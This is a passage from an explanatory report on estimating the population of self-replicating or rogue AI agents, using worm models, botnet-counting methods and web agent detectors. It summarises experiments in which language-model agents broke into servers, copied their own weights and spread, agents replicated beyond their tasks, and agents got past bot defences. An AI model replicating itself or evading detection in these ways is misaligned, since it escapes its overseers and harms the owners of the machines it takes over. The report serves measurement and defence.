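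M is also hard to estimate. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have the graphics processors (GPUs) an agent needs to run its own model, though the fraction is growing and capable models are getting smaller. A copy on a weaker machine can instead send its questions to a model running elsewhere, in which case M depends on how many such copies one GPU can serve.

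*AgentWorm* (2026) applies a similar equation to a different kind of spread, in which a malicious instruction passes between existing agents and their total number does not change. The paper assumes that there are 40,000 active OpenClaw instances, that each contacts five others per cycle, and that defenders clean 5% of compromised instances per cycle. With success rates measured in tests, infection outpaces cleaning by a factor of 21 to 32, and about 95% to 97% of instances end up compromised. This result depends heavily on the assumed contact rate. If each instance contacted another only once every 20 cycles, the outbreak would die out under the same equation.

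### An AI worm on a test network

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described a research worm that provides some evidence about b. The worm used a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. The model was an openly available one from 2025 that ran on a single GPU. The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that included Linux and Windows systems and small connected devices.

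On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines per run and installed working copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations of copies, and the average was about five. Across all runs, the worm made 954 attempts. It identified the right weakness in 82% of them, gained administrator access in 44% of those, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it gained access, so about a third of all attempts produced a new copy. The worm still took over most of the network because different copies kept retrying the difficult machines.

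The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers could not rely on its logs. They checked each machine directly for a running copy. Investigators of a real outbreak would have the same problem with any count reported by the agents themselves.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Fitting the simple model to that point, with one machine infected at the start, gives a doubling time of one day. But growth in the experiment was roughly linear from the beginning, at about three new machines a day, and then slowed, so the infection rate per copy fell as the worm spread. The choice of curve greatly affects estimates outside the laboratory. Over 30 days on a network of unlimited size, linear growth gives fewer than 100 copies and exponential growth gives about a billion.

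The test network was easy to spread through in some respects. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran defensive software. In the main experiment, a shared pool of 30 GPUs ran the model, so copies of the worm did not have to set it up themselves. Guan and colleagues tested that step separately, and it worked in 69% of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster than it would have from a single GPU. On the other hand, they deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm and used a fairly small model.

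### Copying a whole model from server to server

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research examined the copying step more closely. In each run, an agent had to break into one server and install a working system there: the model's weights, the software to run them, and the harness. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

The best open model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%). A larger but slightly older model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, succeeded in 19%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, as the larger one did in 77 of 124 runs. Commercial models can't copy their own weights in this setting, so the researchers had them install the larger Qwen model instead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released in May 2025. Stronger models have come out since, so current success rates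 are probably higher.

Copies could make further copies, but less reliably. With the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, which had different weaknesses. If each copy had only one attempt, three successes in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries, but a copy that keeps running can try again. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model passed through three servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help before the researchers ended the test.

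Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Guan and colleagues' worm needed days to spread. Air and colleagues' agents were probably faster mainly because they had much less to do. Their instructions named the target, which had a single simple weakness, no defensive layers and login details stored where the agent could find them. Air and colleagues expect that finding suitable servers would be the main bottleneck on the real internet, but they did not test this.

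A rough calculation shows how much depends on that missing number. Suppose an attempt takes an hour and one in three succeeds. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders shut down each instance as soon as they detect it, and detection is equally likely every day, they remove about 7% of instances daily.

| Time to find each target | New copies per instance per day | Population |
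|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Doubles about every 2 hours |
| 1 day | 0.32 | Doubles about every 3 days |
| 3 days | 0.11 | Doubles about every 17 days |
| 1 week | 0.05 | Halves about every month |

The population stops growing if agents need about five days to find each target. Better models would raise that limit, and faster detection would lower it. The laboratory results therefore make a self-sustaining population plausible, but they can't establish whether one would grow.

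The birth rate also depends on whether agents try to copy themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, put 21 models in charge of simulated online services without telling them to replicate. More than half showed a marked tendency to create more copies than their tasks required. In one test, Qwen-2.5-72b did so in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. The agents only had to issue an administrative command on a system they were allowed to manage, so the experiment is evidence of how inclined they are to replicate, not of whether they could spread to defended machines.

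### Where the assumptions fail

The equations treat every infected machine as equally likely to reach every vulnerable one. CodeRedII broke this assumption by concentrating on nearby addresses, which Staniford and colleagues thought made it much harder to model. A worm that enters a company's network can spread quickly behind the firewall and then stall until it finds a way out. Copies may also try the same targets. The first version of Code Red grew only linearly for this reason, and copies of one language model might likewise choose the same targets. Guan and colleagues avoided this duplication by having each copy reserve a machine before attacking it.

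Assuming a constant spread rate K is also unsafe. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated an infection passing between AI agents and found that a few agents did most of the spreading. When spreading is this uneven, many outbreaks die out by chance and a few grow quickly, so an average rate describes neither well. Cumulative infections in the simulations also grew roughly linearly, because fewer uninfected agents remained as the infection spread.

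K might rise with the size of the population. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) proposes that collaboration between agents creates a population threshold for takeoff. Biologists call a similar pattern the Allee effect, where members of a group depend on each other's help, so a small group dies out where a larger one would thrive. Agents could help each other by sharing stolen passwords and computing power, as Guan and colleagues' copies did. If such a threshold exists, years of failed small outbreaks would be weak evidence that a large one would fail too.

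The set of targets also shrinks with patching, as it did for Code Red, but an agent that can read about newly discovered flaws can enlarge it. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public only after their model's training ended. Given public information about the flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For an agent like this, M can jump whenever someone publishes a serious flaw, and a population that has been level for months can start growing again.

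## How botnets have been counted

A botnet is a group of compromised computers controlled by one operator. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with traffic, usually without the computers' owners noticing. Botnets are the closest precedent for a hidden population of AI agents. Researchers have occasionally been able to compare a count made from outside a botnet with a nearly complete list of its members.

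Published botnet sizes often disagree. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* reports that counts of Flashback, a botnet of Apple Macs, ranged from just over half a million to a million on a single day. One security firm later reported that the botnet had shrunk to tens of thousands of machines, while another still found 700,000. Deliberate exaggeration may explain some of the disagreement. eWeek's *Botnet sizes exaggerated to gain more funding for defenses* describes a study by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which found published sizes inaccurate and pointed to strong incentives to exaggerate.

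### Machines and addresses in the Torpig botnet

The Torpig botnet stole bank details and passwords from Windows computers. Each infected machine used a rule based on the date to choose which web domain to contact, and the controllers had not registered all of these domains in advance. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues worked out the rule and registered the domains that the machines would contact over the next three weeks (*Your Botnet is My Botnet*, 2009). The infected machines reported to the researchers' server for ten days, until the controllers changed the rule.

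Each report contained an ID that Torpig normally computed from the model and serial number of the machine's hard disk, so it stayed the same when the machine restarted or changed address. The researchers recorded 180,835 IDs. Some machines had the same ID but differed in details such as the version of Windows, and separating them brought the total to 182,914. The researchers then removed 114 sources that were probably other researchers, leaving 182,800 machines. In the same ten days, 1,247,642 IP addresses contacted the server, almost seven times as many.

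The main reason is that internet providers lend addresses to customers from a pool and often replace them. One infected machine used 694 addresses in ten days. Some providers replace addresses much more often than others, so the error varied greatly between countries:

| Country | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
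| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.7 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.8 |

The United States had the most infected machines, but someone who had only the addresses would have concluded that Italy and Germany each had more than twice as many.

Shared addresses have the opposite effect, making a count of addresses too low. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that 9,336 infected machines on private networks, such as those in offices, shared 2,753 public addresses, so counting addresses would have missed more than two-thirds of the machines. Changing addresses had the larger effect on Torpig as a whole, but shared addresses might have mattered more in a botnet made up mostly of office computers.

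The gap between the number of IDs and the number of addresses also grew with the length of the count. Torpig machines reported every 20 minutes and rarely changed address within an hour, so the hourly number of IDs was on average 1.3% below the number of addresses. Over a day, the gap was 36.5%. New addresses kept appearing at about 4,690 an hour for all ten days, although more than three-quarters of the machines had appeared within the first 48 hours.

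The average daily count of addresses, about 180,000, was very close to the total number of machines over the ten days. This was probably a coincidence. Machines that changed addresses during a day were counted more than once, which added about as many to the daily count as were missed because they were switched off.

### Correcting for changing addresses

Counting IP addresses over a short period limits overcounting but misses machines that are offline at the time. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) measured the overcounting on RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers keep in their homes and offices. Every device has a permanent ID, so the true number is known. Counting addresses gave 1.14 times the true number over one day, 2.06 times over a week and 5.12 times over four weeks.

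The researchers proposed a correction based on how long each internet provider lets customers keep an address. If a machine keeps each address for d days and the count lasts T days, it uses on average

1 + T/d

addresses. With a new address every day, a machine would use about eight in a week, because the first and last addresses usually extend beyond the week. Dividing the number of addresses by this figure gives an estimate of the number of machines. (The full method averages over the different values of d at each provider.) On the Atlas devices the estimate was 2% too low over one day and 9% too low over four weeks.

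Böck and colleagues also applied the correction to parts of two real botnets. One was Mirai, which infected cameras and home routers. Over 28 days in February 2018, they observed 37,389 Mirai addresses in the networks they studied and estimated that these belonged to 8,654 machines. An older method, which adds up the largest number of addresses active at once in each network, gave 2,673. The highest and lowest figures from the same data differed by a factor of 14, and the machines had no permanent ID that could show which figure was right. The corrected figure is probably the best of the three, since the older method failed badly in the Atlas tests when the researchers simulated patchy monitoring.

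The correction is less reliable when infections are short. If a provider changes addresses daily, seven addresses seen in a week could belong to one machine infected all week or to seven machines each infected for a day. The correction counts them as one machine. When infections are brief, the corrected count therefore falls below the footprint (the total seen over the period) and towards the average live population.

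### Footprints, live populations and clones

The footprint and the live population can differ greatly. *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)* (Rajab, Zarfoss et al., 2007) studied botnets whose machines received orders in online chat channels, which the researchers could join. The largest footprints exceeded 450,000 when counted by user ID, but were around 100,000 when counted by address. Live populations were usually a few thousand, because the chat servers had limited capacity and machines came and went quickly.

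IDs gave the higher count here but the lower one for Torpig, because Torpig's IDs depended on hardware, while a chat ID was only a nickname and one machine could use several. Controllers also ordered their machines to open extra connections, called clones, each of which looked like another member. In 20 botnets with a combined footprint of about 130,000 machines, Rajab and colleagues found orders that created 2,383,500 clones, or about 18 per machine. Controllers sometimes moved machines temporarily between botnets, so adding up the botnets' sizes could count the same machine more than once.

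Devices infected with Mirai probed random addresses for new victims, and the malware copied each target's address into a part of the packet that normally contains a random number. This distinctive fingerprint helped researchers count the live population. For *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) recorded the probes with a telescope of 4.7 million unused addresses. Chance alone should have produced about 86 packets with the fingerprint among the roughly 370 billion that the telescope received over seven months, but the researchers found 116 billion.

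These packets came from 55.4 million addresses. To estimate the botnet's size, Antonakakis and colleagues counted only the sources that were scanning at the start of each hour, and dropped any that had been silent for 20 minutes. By this measure, Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September 2016, peaked at about 600,000 in November and fell to roughly 100,000 by the end of February. A device that sent five random probes a second would have hit the telescope about every three minutes, so the 20-minute limit should have excluded few active scanners.

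Reports from Mirai's victims provide a rough check on the telescope's estimates. Google recorded 158,800 addresses during one minute of an attack in September 2016, and the hosting company OVH reported 145,000 devices in another attack that month. Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, considers OVH's figure consistent with the researchers' own observations. Both figures are below the telescope's estimate for the time, which would make sense if each attack used only some of the infected devices.

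The peak of 600,000 includes botnets run by different people. Mirai's author published its code at the end of September, and other criminals started using it. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. The fingerprint showed only that a device was running Mirai, so separating the botnets required other evidence, such as which control servers the devices looked up.

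### Impostors in the Storm botnet

A count can also include other people's activity. The Storm botnet had no central server that researchers could take over. Its machines found each other through a peer-to-peer network, in which each member keeps a list of others. *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* (Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, 2008) describes a crawler that asked members for their lists, contacted every member listed, and repeated the process. A raw count of one day's results would have given more than 900,000 IDs or more than 300,000 addresses, but the number of infected machines was probably below 40,000.

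An error in Storm's code helped to expose the false members. Its random number generator could produce only 32,767 different IDs, so more than 860,000 of the IDs could not have come from a working copy of Storm. The valid IDs were no use for counting infected machines either, because several machines could share an ID.

Many false members came from people studying Storm or trying to disrupt it. On one day in April 2008, Kanich and colleagues listed seven other parties on the network, including one in Germany that was flooding it with thousands of fake addresses. Their own crawler used a new random ID for every message, so anyone counting IDs would over time have mistaken it for millions of infected machines.

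The researchers removed members that never answered, sent invalid addresses too often or announced new members implausibly fast. The number left closely matched the number with valid Storm IDs, good evidence that the filters worked. But Kanich and colleagues warn that a careful imitation could pass any such test. Controllers could also make some of their own machines behave oddly, so researchers would mistake them for impostors and leave them out of the count.

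### Estimating the members that nobody saw

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that one team lists 500 members of a botnet, another lists 400, and 100 members appear on both lists. A quarter of the second list is therefore also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of the botnet, the first must contain about a quarter of all members, which makes the total 2,000. In general,

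N = M × C / R

where M and C are the lengths of the lists, R is the number of members on both and N is the estimated population. The two lists contain 800 different members, so the estimate implies that another 1,200 escaped both teams.

The estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small. Lists of 50 and 40 from the same botnet would share one member on average. If they shared two, the estimate would be 1,000, and if they shared none, the formula would divide by zero. A common variant, (M + 1)(C + 1)/(R + 1) − 1, avoids the division by zero but can't make up for the lack of data.

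The method makes four assumptions. The population is closed, so no members join or leave between the lists. The teams match members correctly. The lists are independent, so being on one doesn't change a member's chance of being on the other. And all members have the same chance of appearing on a given list. The following table shows how the estimate changes when one assumption fails, for a population of 2,000 and lists of 500 and 400.

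| What goes wrong | Apparent overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 2,000 |
| Half the population is replaced between the lists | 50 | 4,000 |
| Half the members on both lists change address in between | 50 | 4,000 |
| 50 members of the first list share addresses with 50 others on the second | 150 | 1,333 |
| The second team copies 100 of its entries from the first list | 175 | 1,143 |
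| Half the members are nine times as easy to find, for both teams | 164 | 1,220 |
| One half is nine times as easy for the first team to find, the other half for the second | 36 | 5,556 |

The estimate is too high if something reduces the overlap between the lists, and too low if something increases it. If members leave but none join, the formula still estimates the population at the time of the first list. If members join but none leave, it estimates the population at the time of the second. If members both join and leave, the estimate can be larger than the number of members that ever existed, which is 3,000 in the table's example.

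Botnets violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Torpig gained an estimated 49,294 new infections in ten days, more than a quarter of its footprint. Two lists of its German addresses from different days would have shared few entries, even if they covered exactly the same machines. False matches also happen. Antonakakis and colleagues compared the addresses that attacked Mirai's victims with those that probed their network telescope, and noted that a provider might have reassigned an unrelated attacker's old address to a Mirai device.

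Unequal chances of detection don't bias the estimate if one of the lists is a random sample. If the second team is equally likely to find every member, its list will, on average, have the same proportions of easy-to-find and hard-to-find members as the population, whatever biases the first list has. But it is very hard to get a random sample of a hidden population.

### Chao's lower bound

When detection chances vary, it is often safer to estimate a minimum. A bound devised by the statistician Anne Chao uses the number of members that appear on exactly one list (f₁) and on exactly two (f₂). With many lists, the number of unseen members is at least about

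f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose 30 daily lists contain 800 different members, of which 400 appear once and 200 appear twice. The bound is 400²/(2 × 200) = 400 unseen members, so the population is at least about 1,200.

The formula comes from the case where all members are equally easy to find. If each member appears at random on an average of λ lists, a share e^(−λ) appears on none, λe^(−λ) on exactly one and (λ²/2)e^(−λ) on exactly two. Squaring the share on exactly one list and dividing by twice the share on exactly two gives the share on none. If some members are harder to find than others, more go unseen than the formula predicts, so its result is a minimum.

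The lower bound still depends on matching machines correctly. A machine that returns with a new address looks like another member seen only once, which raises f₁ and can lower f₂. The lower bound may then be far above the true population.

### Counting used internet addresses

Capture–recapture has worked on a large scale for a related problem, estimating how many IPv4 addresses are in use. In *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture*, Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013) combined seven sources. They sent test messages to every allocated address and recorded which ones replied. The other sources included the addresses of unregistered Wikipedia editors, users of the gaming platform Steam and suspected spam senders. The test messages alone found about 525 million used addresses, and all the sources together found 714 million.

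Each source was more likely to include some addresses than others. Servers tend to answer test messages but aren't used to play games, while the opposite is true of home computers. This resembles the case in the last row of the table above, where the two-list formula gives far too high an estimate. Other kinds of dependence between sources would make the estimate too low.

Zander and colleagues therefore used models that estimate the dependence. With three lists, for example, one can check whether the first two overlap more than they would by chance among the addresses on the third. The models assume that the same dependence holds for addresses on none of the lists, which nobody can check directly. The researchers also made separate estimates for groups of similar addresses, such as those in the same country.

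The estimate was 950 to 1,090 million used addresses, so the seven sources had missed between a quarter and a third of them. The researchers thought even this estimate was probably too low, partly because devices such as office printers may not appear in any source. Matching was easy because they were counting addresses, and an address is the same on every list, though they had to remove forged addresses from one source. For botnets and AI agents, an address is only indirect evidence of what is being counted.

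### Applying these methods to AI agents

Torpig was unusually easy to count because its machines had lasting IDs and all reported to one place. Copies of an AI agent can have the same model, harness and instructions, and they have no equivalent of a hard disk's serial number. An agent could give itself an ID, but a new copy might inherit it, or the agent might change it after a restart.

A takeover like Stone-Gross and colleagues' might still work if the instances depend on a common server, for example to exchange messages or store what they have learned. Whoever controlled that server could count connections, but the number of instances would remain uncertain. One instance can open several connections, as happened with the clones in Rajab and colleagues' botnets, and several instances can share one connection.

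Short lifetimes make every count harder. Even if it could tell instances apart, an hourly count, which worked well for Torpig, would record all 50 of the six-minute instances in the earlier price-comparison example, ten times their live population. A one-minute count would be closer, but it could miss an instance that sent nothing during that minute because it was waiting for its model to respond.

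Capture–recapture has the same difficulty. If two websites list their visitors an hour apart, an instance that runs for only six minutes cannot appear on both lists. The websites would have to compare visits from the same few minutes, or count something that lasts longer, such as operators or the machines that agents run on.

IP addresses would be a poor way to match agent instances, since several instances can share an address, and a service that switched addresses between requests could make each instance look like several visitors. Böck and colleagues corrected only for changing addresses. They removed from the Mirai data any networks where many customers shared a pool of addresses and the same infection moved from one address to another within minutes. Agents that run in data centres or use proxy services could look much like the removed traffic.

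Counting addresses could work better for agents that run their own models on hijacked servers than it did for Torpig, because a server in a data centre usually keeps its address for longer than a home computer does. But one server could run many instances, so the total would be a minimum for the number of instances.

The lists are also unlikely to be independent. Copies of one agent tend to make similar choices, so two websites may detect the same ones, which would make the estimate too low. If a swarm divides websites among its instances, each instance may visit only one of the two sites, which would make the estimate too high. More lists would help reveal such patterns, but websites may be unwilling to share their visitor logs. *Collaborative and privacy-preserving estimation of IP address space utilisation* (2017) presents a form of capture–recapture that lets organisations combine their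 lists without revealing the addresses to each other. Websites could adapt it to agents if they first agreed on an identifier that lasts long enough to match.

Researchers' agents could contaminate the lists, as crawlers did with Storm. When a security team tests agents on the open internet, other teams may record the traffic as real, and an agent built to imitate a rogue one could be impossible to tell from the original. A programming error helped Kanich and colleagues recognise Storm's real members, but a population of agents may not have a similar error. Research groups could reduce the contamination by telling each other when and from which addresses they run tests.

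## Laboratory tests of agent detectors

A website can observe much more about its visitors than a network telescope can, because it replies to them and the visit continues. To build detectors for AI agents, researchers send known agents and known people to a website they control, record each visit, and train a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases) to tell the agents from the people. Several of these detectors made almost no mistakes in tests in 2026. Using one to count agents on real websites is much harder, because even a small error rate among human visitors can produce more false alarms than there are agents.

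### What a website can observe

The IP address shows which network a visit comes from. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to a set of test sites. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, always connected through one company's infrastructure. The cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, each connected through more than 30 networks because they relay their traffic through home internet connections. An agent that runs on its user's computer has the user's IP address, so the address doesn't reveal the agent.

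Before a browser sends an encrypted request, it performs a handshake in which it lists the encryption methods and options it supports. The list depends on the software, and a tool called JA4 condenses it into a short code. ChatGPT Agent's code was unique among the tools that Fayolle and colleagues tested, but agents running in an ordinary copy of Chrome mostly had the same codes as a person using Chrome. Differences in the handshake can also reflect the computer more than the agent. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, six agents fell into two groups according to the encryption method they listed first, probably because their machines had different processors.

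A request contains headers, short lines that describe the browser and the purpose of the request, such as the user-agent string. *Whose Agent Are You?* reports that 89% of requests from the agent Browser Use combined headers in ways that no real browser would, and that 93% of requests from another agent, AutoGen, named different browsers in different headers.

Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read properties of the browser, such as the screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 cores and a 1280 by 960 pixel screen both in Fayolle and colleagues' tests and in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026). Simple programs that download a page without running its scripts do not reveal these properties.

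The script can also record behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that three of their seven agents pasted text into forms instead of typing it. Others typed far faster than any person, with average gaps between keystrokes of about 5 milliseconds for Browser Use and 1 millisecond for Manus. People typed much less regularly and often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. Every agent's pointer jumped straight to whatever the agent clicked, without moving across the page.

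### Near-perfect scores on test websites

The three studies gave their visitors different things to do. Wang and colleagues built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum. *Whose Agent Are You?* used seven pages designed to make agents behave differently from one another, with features such as a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. Fayolle and colleagues asked agents to fill in a short form on ten versions of a simple site, nine of them protected by various bot defences.

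| | Wang and colleagues | *Whose Agent Are You?* | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent sessions | 7,000 | 180 | About 1,035 |
| Human sessions | 546, by 56 students | 30, by 30 people | 40, by the researchers |
| Score from IP address | – | – | 60% |
| Score from handshake | – | 77% | 45% |
| Score from headers | – | 82% | – |
| Score from browser properties | 0.82 | – | 93% |
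| Score from behaviour | 0.999 | 100% | – |
| Score from everything | 1.000 | 100% | 99.3% |

The percentages are the share of visits that the classifier labelled correctly. Wang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of each kind of case that the classifier found with the share of its labels that were correct. A perfect F1 score is 1. Fayolle and colleagues' figure for browser properties also includes some headers.

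These scores come from a harder task than counting requires, because the classifiers had to name the agent. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from the handshake or the headers alone, since Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT looked almost identical at those layers. That mistake wouldn't affect a count of all agents together. Labelling a person as an agent would inflate the count, and the studies have much less data on people.

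The test sites also contributed to the perfect scores. Four of the six agents in *Whose Agent Are You?* skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs, and the classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened. All the human participants used the same laptop, so the classifier could recognise people partly by their laptop. When the researchers removed features that might identify the device or network, the F1 score for recognising people from the handshake fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but the score from behaviour alone was still perfect.

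To test their detector on an unfamiliar task, Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third. The F1 score based on behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, and was lowest for the flight-booking form, which required kinds of input that the other tasks did not. Adding browser properties brought the score back up to at least 0.93, but those properties partly reflect the particular machines in the experiment. The students used their own computers, while the agents used computers belonging to the researchers or the agents' providers, so this test may overstate how well browser properties separate people from agents in general.

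Unfamiliar agents are a bigger problem, because each classifier can only assign the groups it was trained on and so must label a new agent as one of the old ones or as a person. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors trained on only two groups, humans and bots. Three each labelled between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human, while the fourth caught every agent. The researchers then trained new classifiers on examples that included agents as a third group, and these also caught every agent.

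All of those examples came from one model, Claude, controlling Chrome through a tool called Playwright. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that their detectors recognised the way Playwright produces clicks and scrolling rather than any sign of a language model. Many agents use Playwright, but so do ordinary scripts. The bots in the study were simulated, so the study could not show whether the detectors would also classify a real Playwright script as an agent. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), while the agents filled in forms and read articles, which would have made humans and agents easier to tell apart.

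*Known By Their Actions* (2026) comes closer to detecting the model itself. Its classifier uses agents' actions on a page to distinguish the models behind them, even when the agents all use the same browser set-up. This could help separate agents from scripts, although the study compared models only with each other.

Detectors that websites already use did worse than the experimental ones. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The exception, Manus, is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves. In Fayolle and colleagues' study, two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence on the test sites when they ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model.

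### Three months of uninvited visitors

Fayolle and colleagues also monitored uninvited visitors to their sites between 8 January and 8 May 2026, excluding the four weeks in which they ran their own tests. The visitors were mainly search engines' and AI companies' crawlers, simple downloading programs and security scanners. The researchers' classifier did not clearly match any of them to one of the six agents.

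The scarcity of agent visits is weak evidence of how many agents were active. The sites had a random domain name, and the researchers left them unadvertised to keep people away. An agent usually visits a site because its task or a link leads there, and hardly anything led to these. Very few Chrome users would have visited either, even though Chrome is widely used.

The classifier might have missed some agents even if they had visited. Most visitors did not run the page's scripts, so the classifier lacked its best source of information for those visits. In the laboratory, it labelled only 81% of visits correctly from the address and handshake alone, and most of its mistakes involved agents running on a user's own machine. It also covered only six agents, in the versions available early in the year.

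The result suggests that these six agents were not roaming the web in large numbers the way crawlers do. To learn more, researchers would have to run their detector on a busy online shop or forum, where nearly all the visitors might be people and the main problem would be mistaking them for agents.

### From flags to an estimate

Two numbers describe a detector's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real agents that it flags, and specificity is the share of other visitors that it correctly leaves unflagged. If a is the true share of agents among visitors, the share that the detector flags is

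f = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the agents it catches and the second is the false alarms. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain a gives

f = (1 − specificity) + a × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

a = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

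Suppose that a website has a million visits and agents make 0.1% of them, or 1,000. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 950 of the agent visits. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000 visits, which is 9,990. About 91% of its 10,940 flags are therefore false. Counting every flag as an agent visit would put the agents' share at 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity gives the true share, since (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

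That only works if the two error rates are right. The table shows what happens when the researchers believe that their detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, but it performs differently on the real website. The true share of agents is 0.1% in every row.

| Real sensitivity | Real specificity | Flags per million visits | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 10,940 | 0.10% |
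| 95% | 98.5% | 15,935 | 0.63% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 5,945 | −0.43% |
| 50% | 99% | 10,490 | 0.05% |

An error of half a percentage point in specificity makes the estimate either six times too high or negative, while an error of 45 points in sensitivity only halves it. Specificity matters more because nearly all the visitors are people. If agents made 10% of the visits, the mistake in the second row would produce an estimate of 10.5%, which is close enough for most purposes.

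The laboratory tests are far too small to establish specificity this precisely. If a detector makes no mistakes on n people, its real false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by the same reasoning that gave the number of probes needed to hit a telescope. *Whose Agent Are You?* had 30 participants, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a fifth of their data, or about 109 human sessions, which is too few to rule out a rate of nearly 3%, and sessions by the same student are not independent. Showing 99.9% specificity would take about 3,000 people without a single false alarm, and they would have to resemble the website's visitors. Students booking imaginary flights may not resemble people who use screen readers or password managers that fill in forms automatically.

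A detector's sensitivity also depends on which agents are present. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which nine combinations of model and browser software each completed an online survey 40 times. An instruction hidden in the page's code caught the five combinations that used Nanobrowser, a free browser extension, in every run, but never caught the four commercial agents. Logging attempts to paste text caught two of the commercial agents in every run but never caught the Nanobrowser combinations. On a website where half the agents were Nanobrowser combinations and half were these commercial agents, the hidden instruction would have a sensitivity of 50%.

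High sensitivity is also useless on its own. Choudhary and colleagues searched for the smallest set of measurements that would catch every agent. A classifier using only the straightness of the pointer's path did so, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent. With 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, the denominator of the correction formula is zero, so the flags contain no information about how many agents there are.

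### How many Twitter accounts were bots?

Social media researchers faced these problems years before AI agents appeared. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on more than a thousand features of Twitter accounts, such as when they posted and whom they followed. They estimated that between 9% and 15% of active accounts were bots. A public version of their tool, Botometer, became a standard way for social scientists to measure bots in political debates.

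Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer for three months on 4,134 English and German accounts already known to be bots or people. It missed many bots and flagged many people as bots, and it did worse in German. Scores also varied over time, so the same account could be classified as human one week and as a bot another. They concluded that most social science studies using the tool would unknowingly count many people as bots and vice versa.

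Suppose a tool flags 12% of accounts and has 90% sensitivity. After correcting for its errors, the share of bots is about 8% if its specificity is 95%, but only 2.5% if its specificity is 90%. Real error rates probably differed between languages and topics, so no single correction would have worked for every study.

The share of false or spam accounts on Twitter became a legal dispute in 2022, when Elon Musk tried to withdraw from his agreement to buy the company. Twitter had long told investors that such accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", the users it could show advertisements to. Its staff estimated this by reviewing random samples of accounts with private information such as IP addresses and phone numbers. Musk's lawyers used Botometer and put the share at about a third of the accounts visible in early July. Twitter replied that Botometer had earlier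 rated Musk's own account as likely to be a bot.

The two figures measured different things, so neither refuted the other. Twitter counted spam among the users left after it had removed accounts it knew were fake, while Botometer looked for automation among accounts that posted publicly. A search for automation can pick up an automated weather account, which is not spam, and miss spam that a person is paid to post by hand. Accounts that post constantly are also much more visible than those that only read. Musk completed the purchase before the case came to trial, so no court settled the matter.

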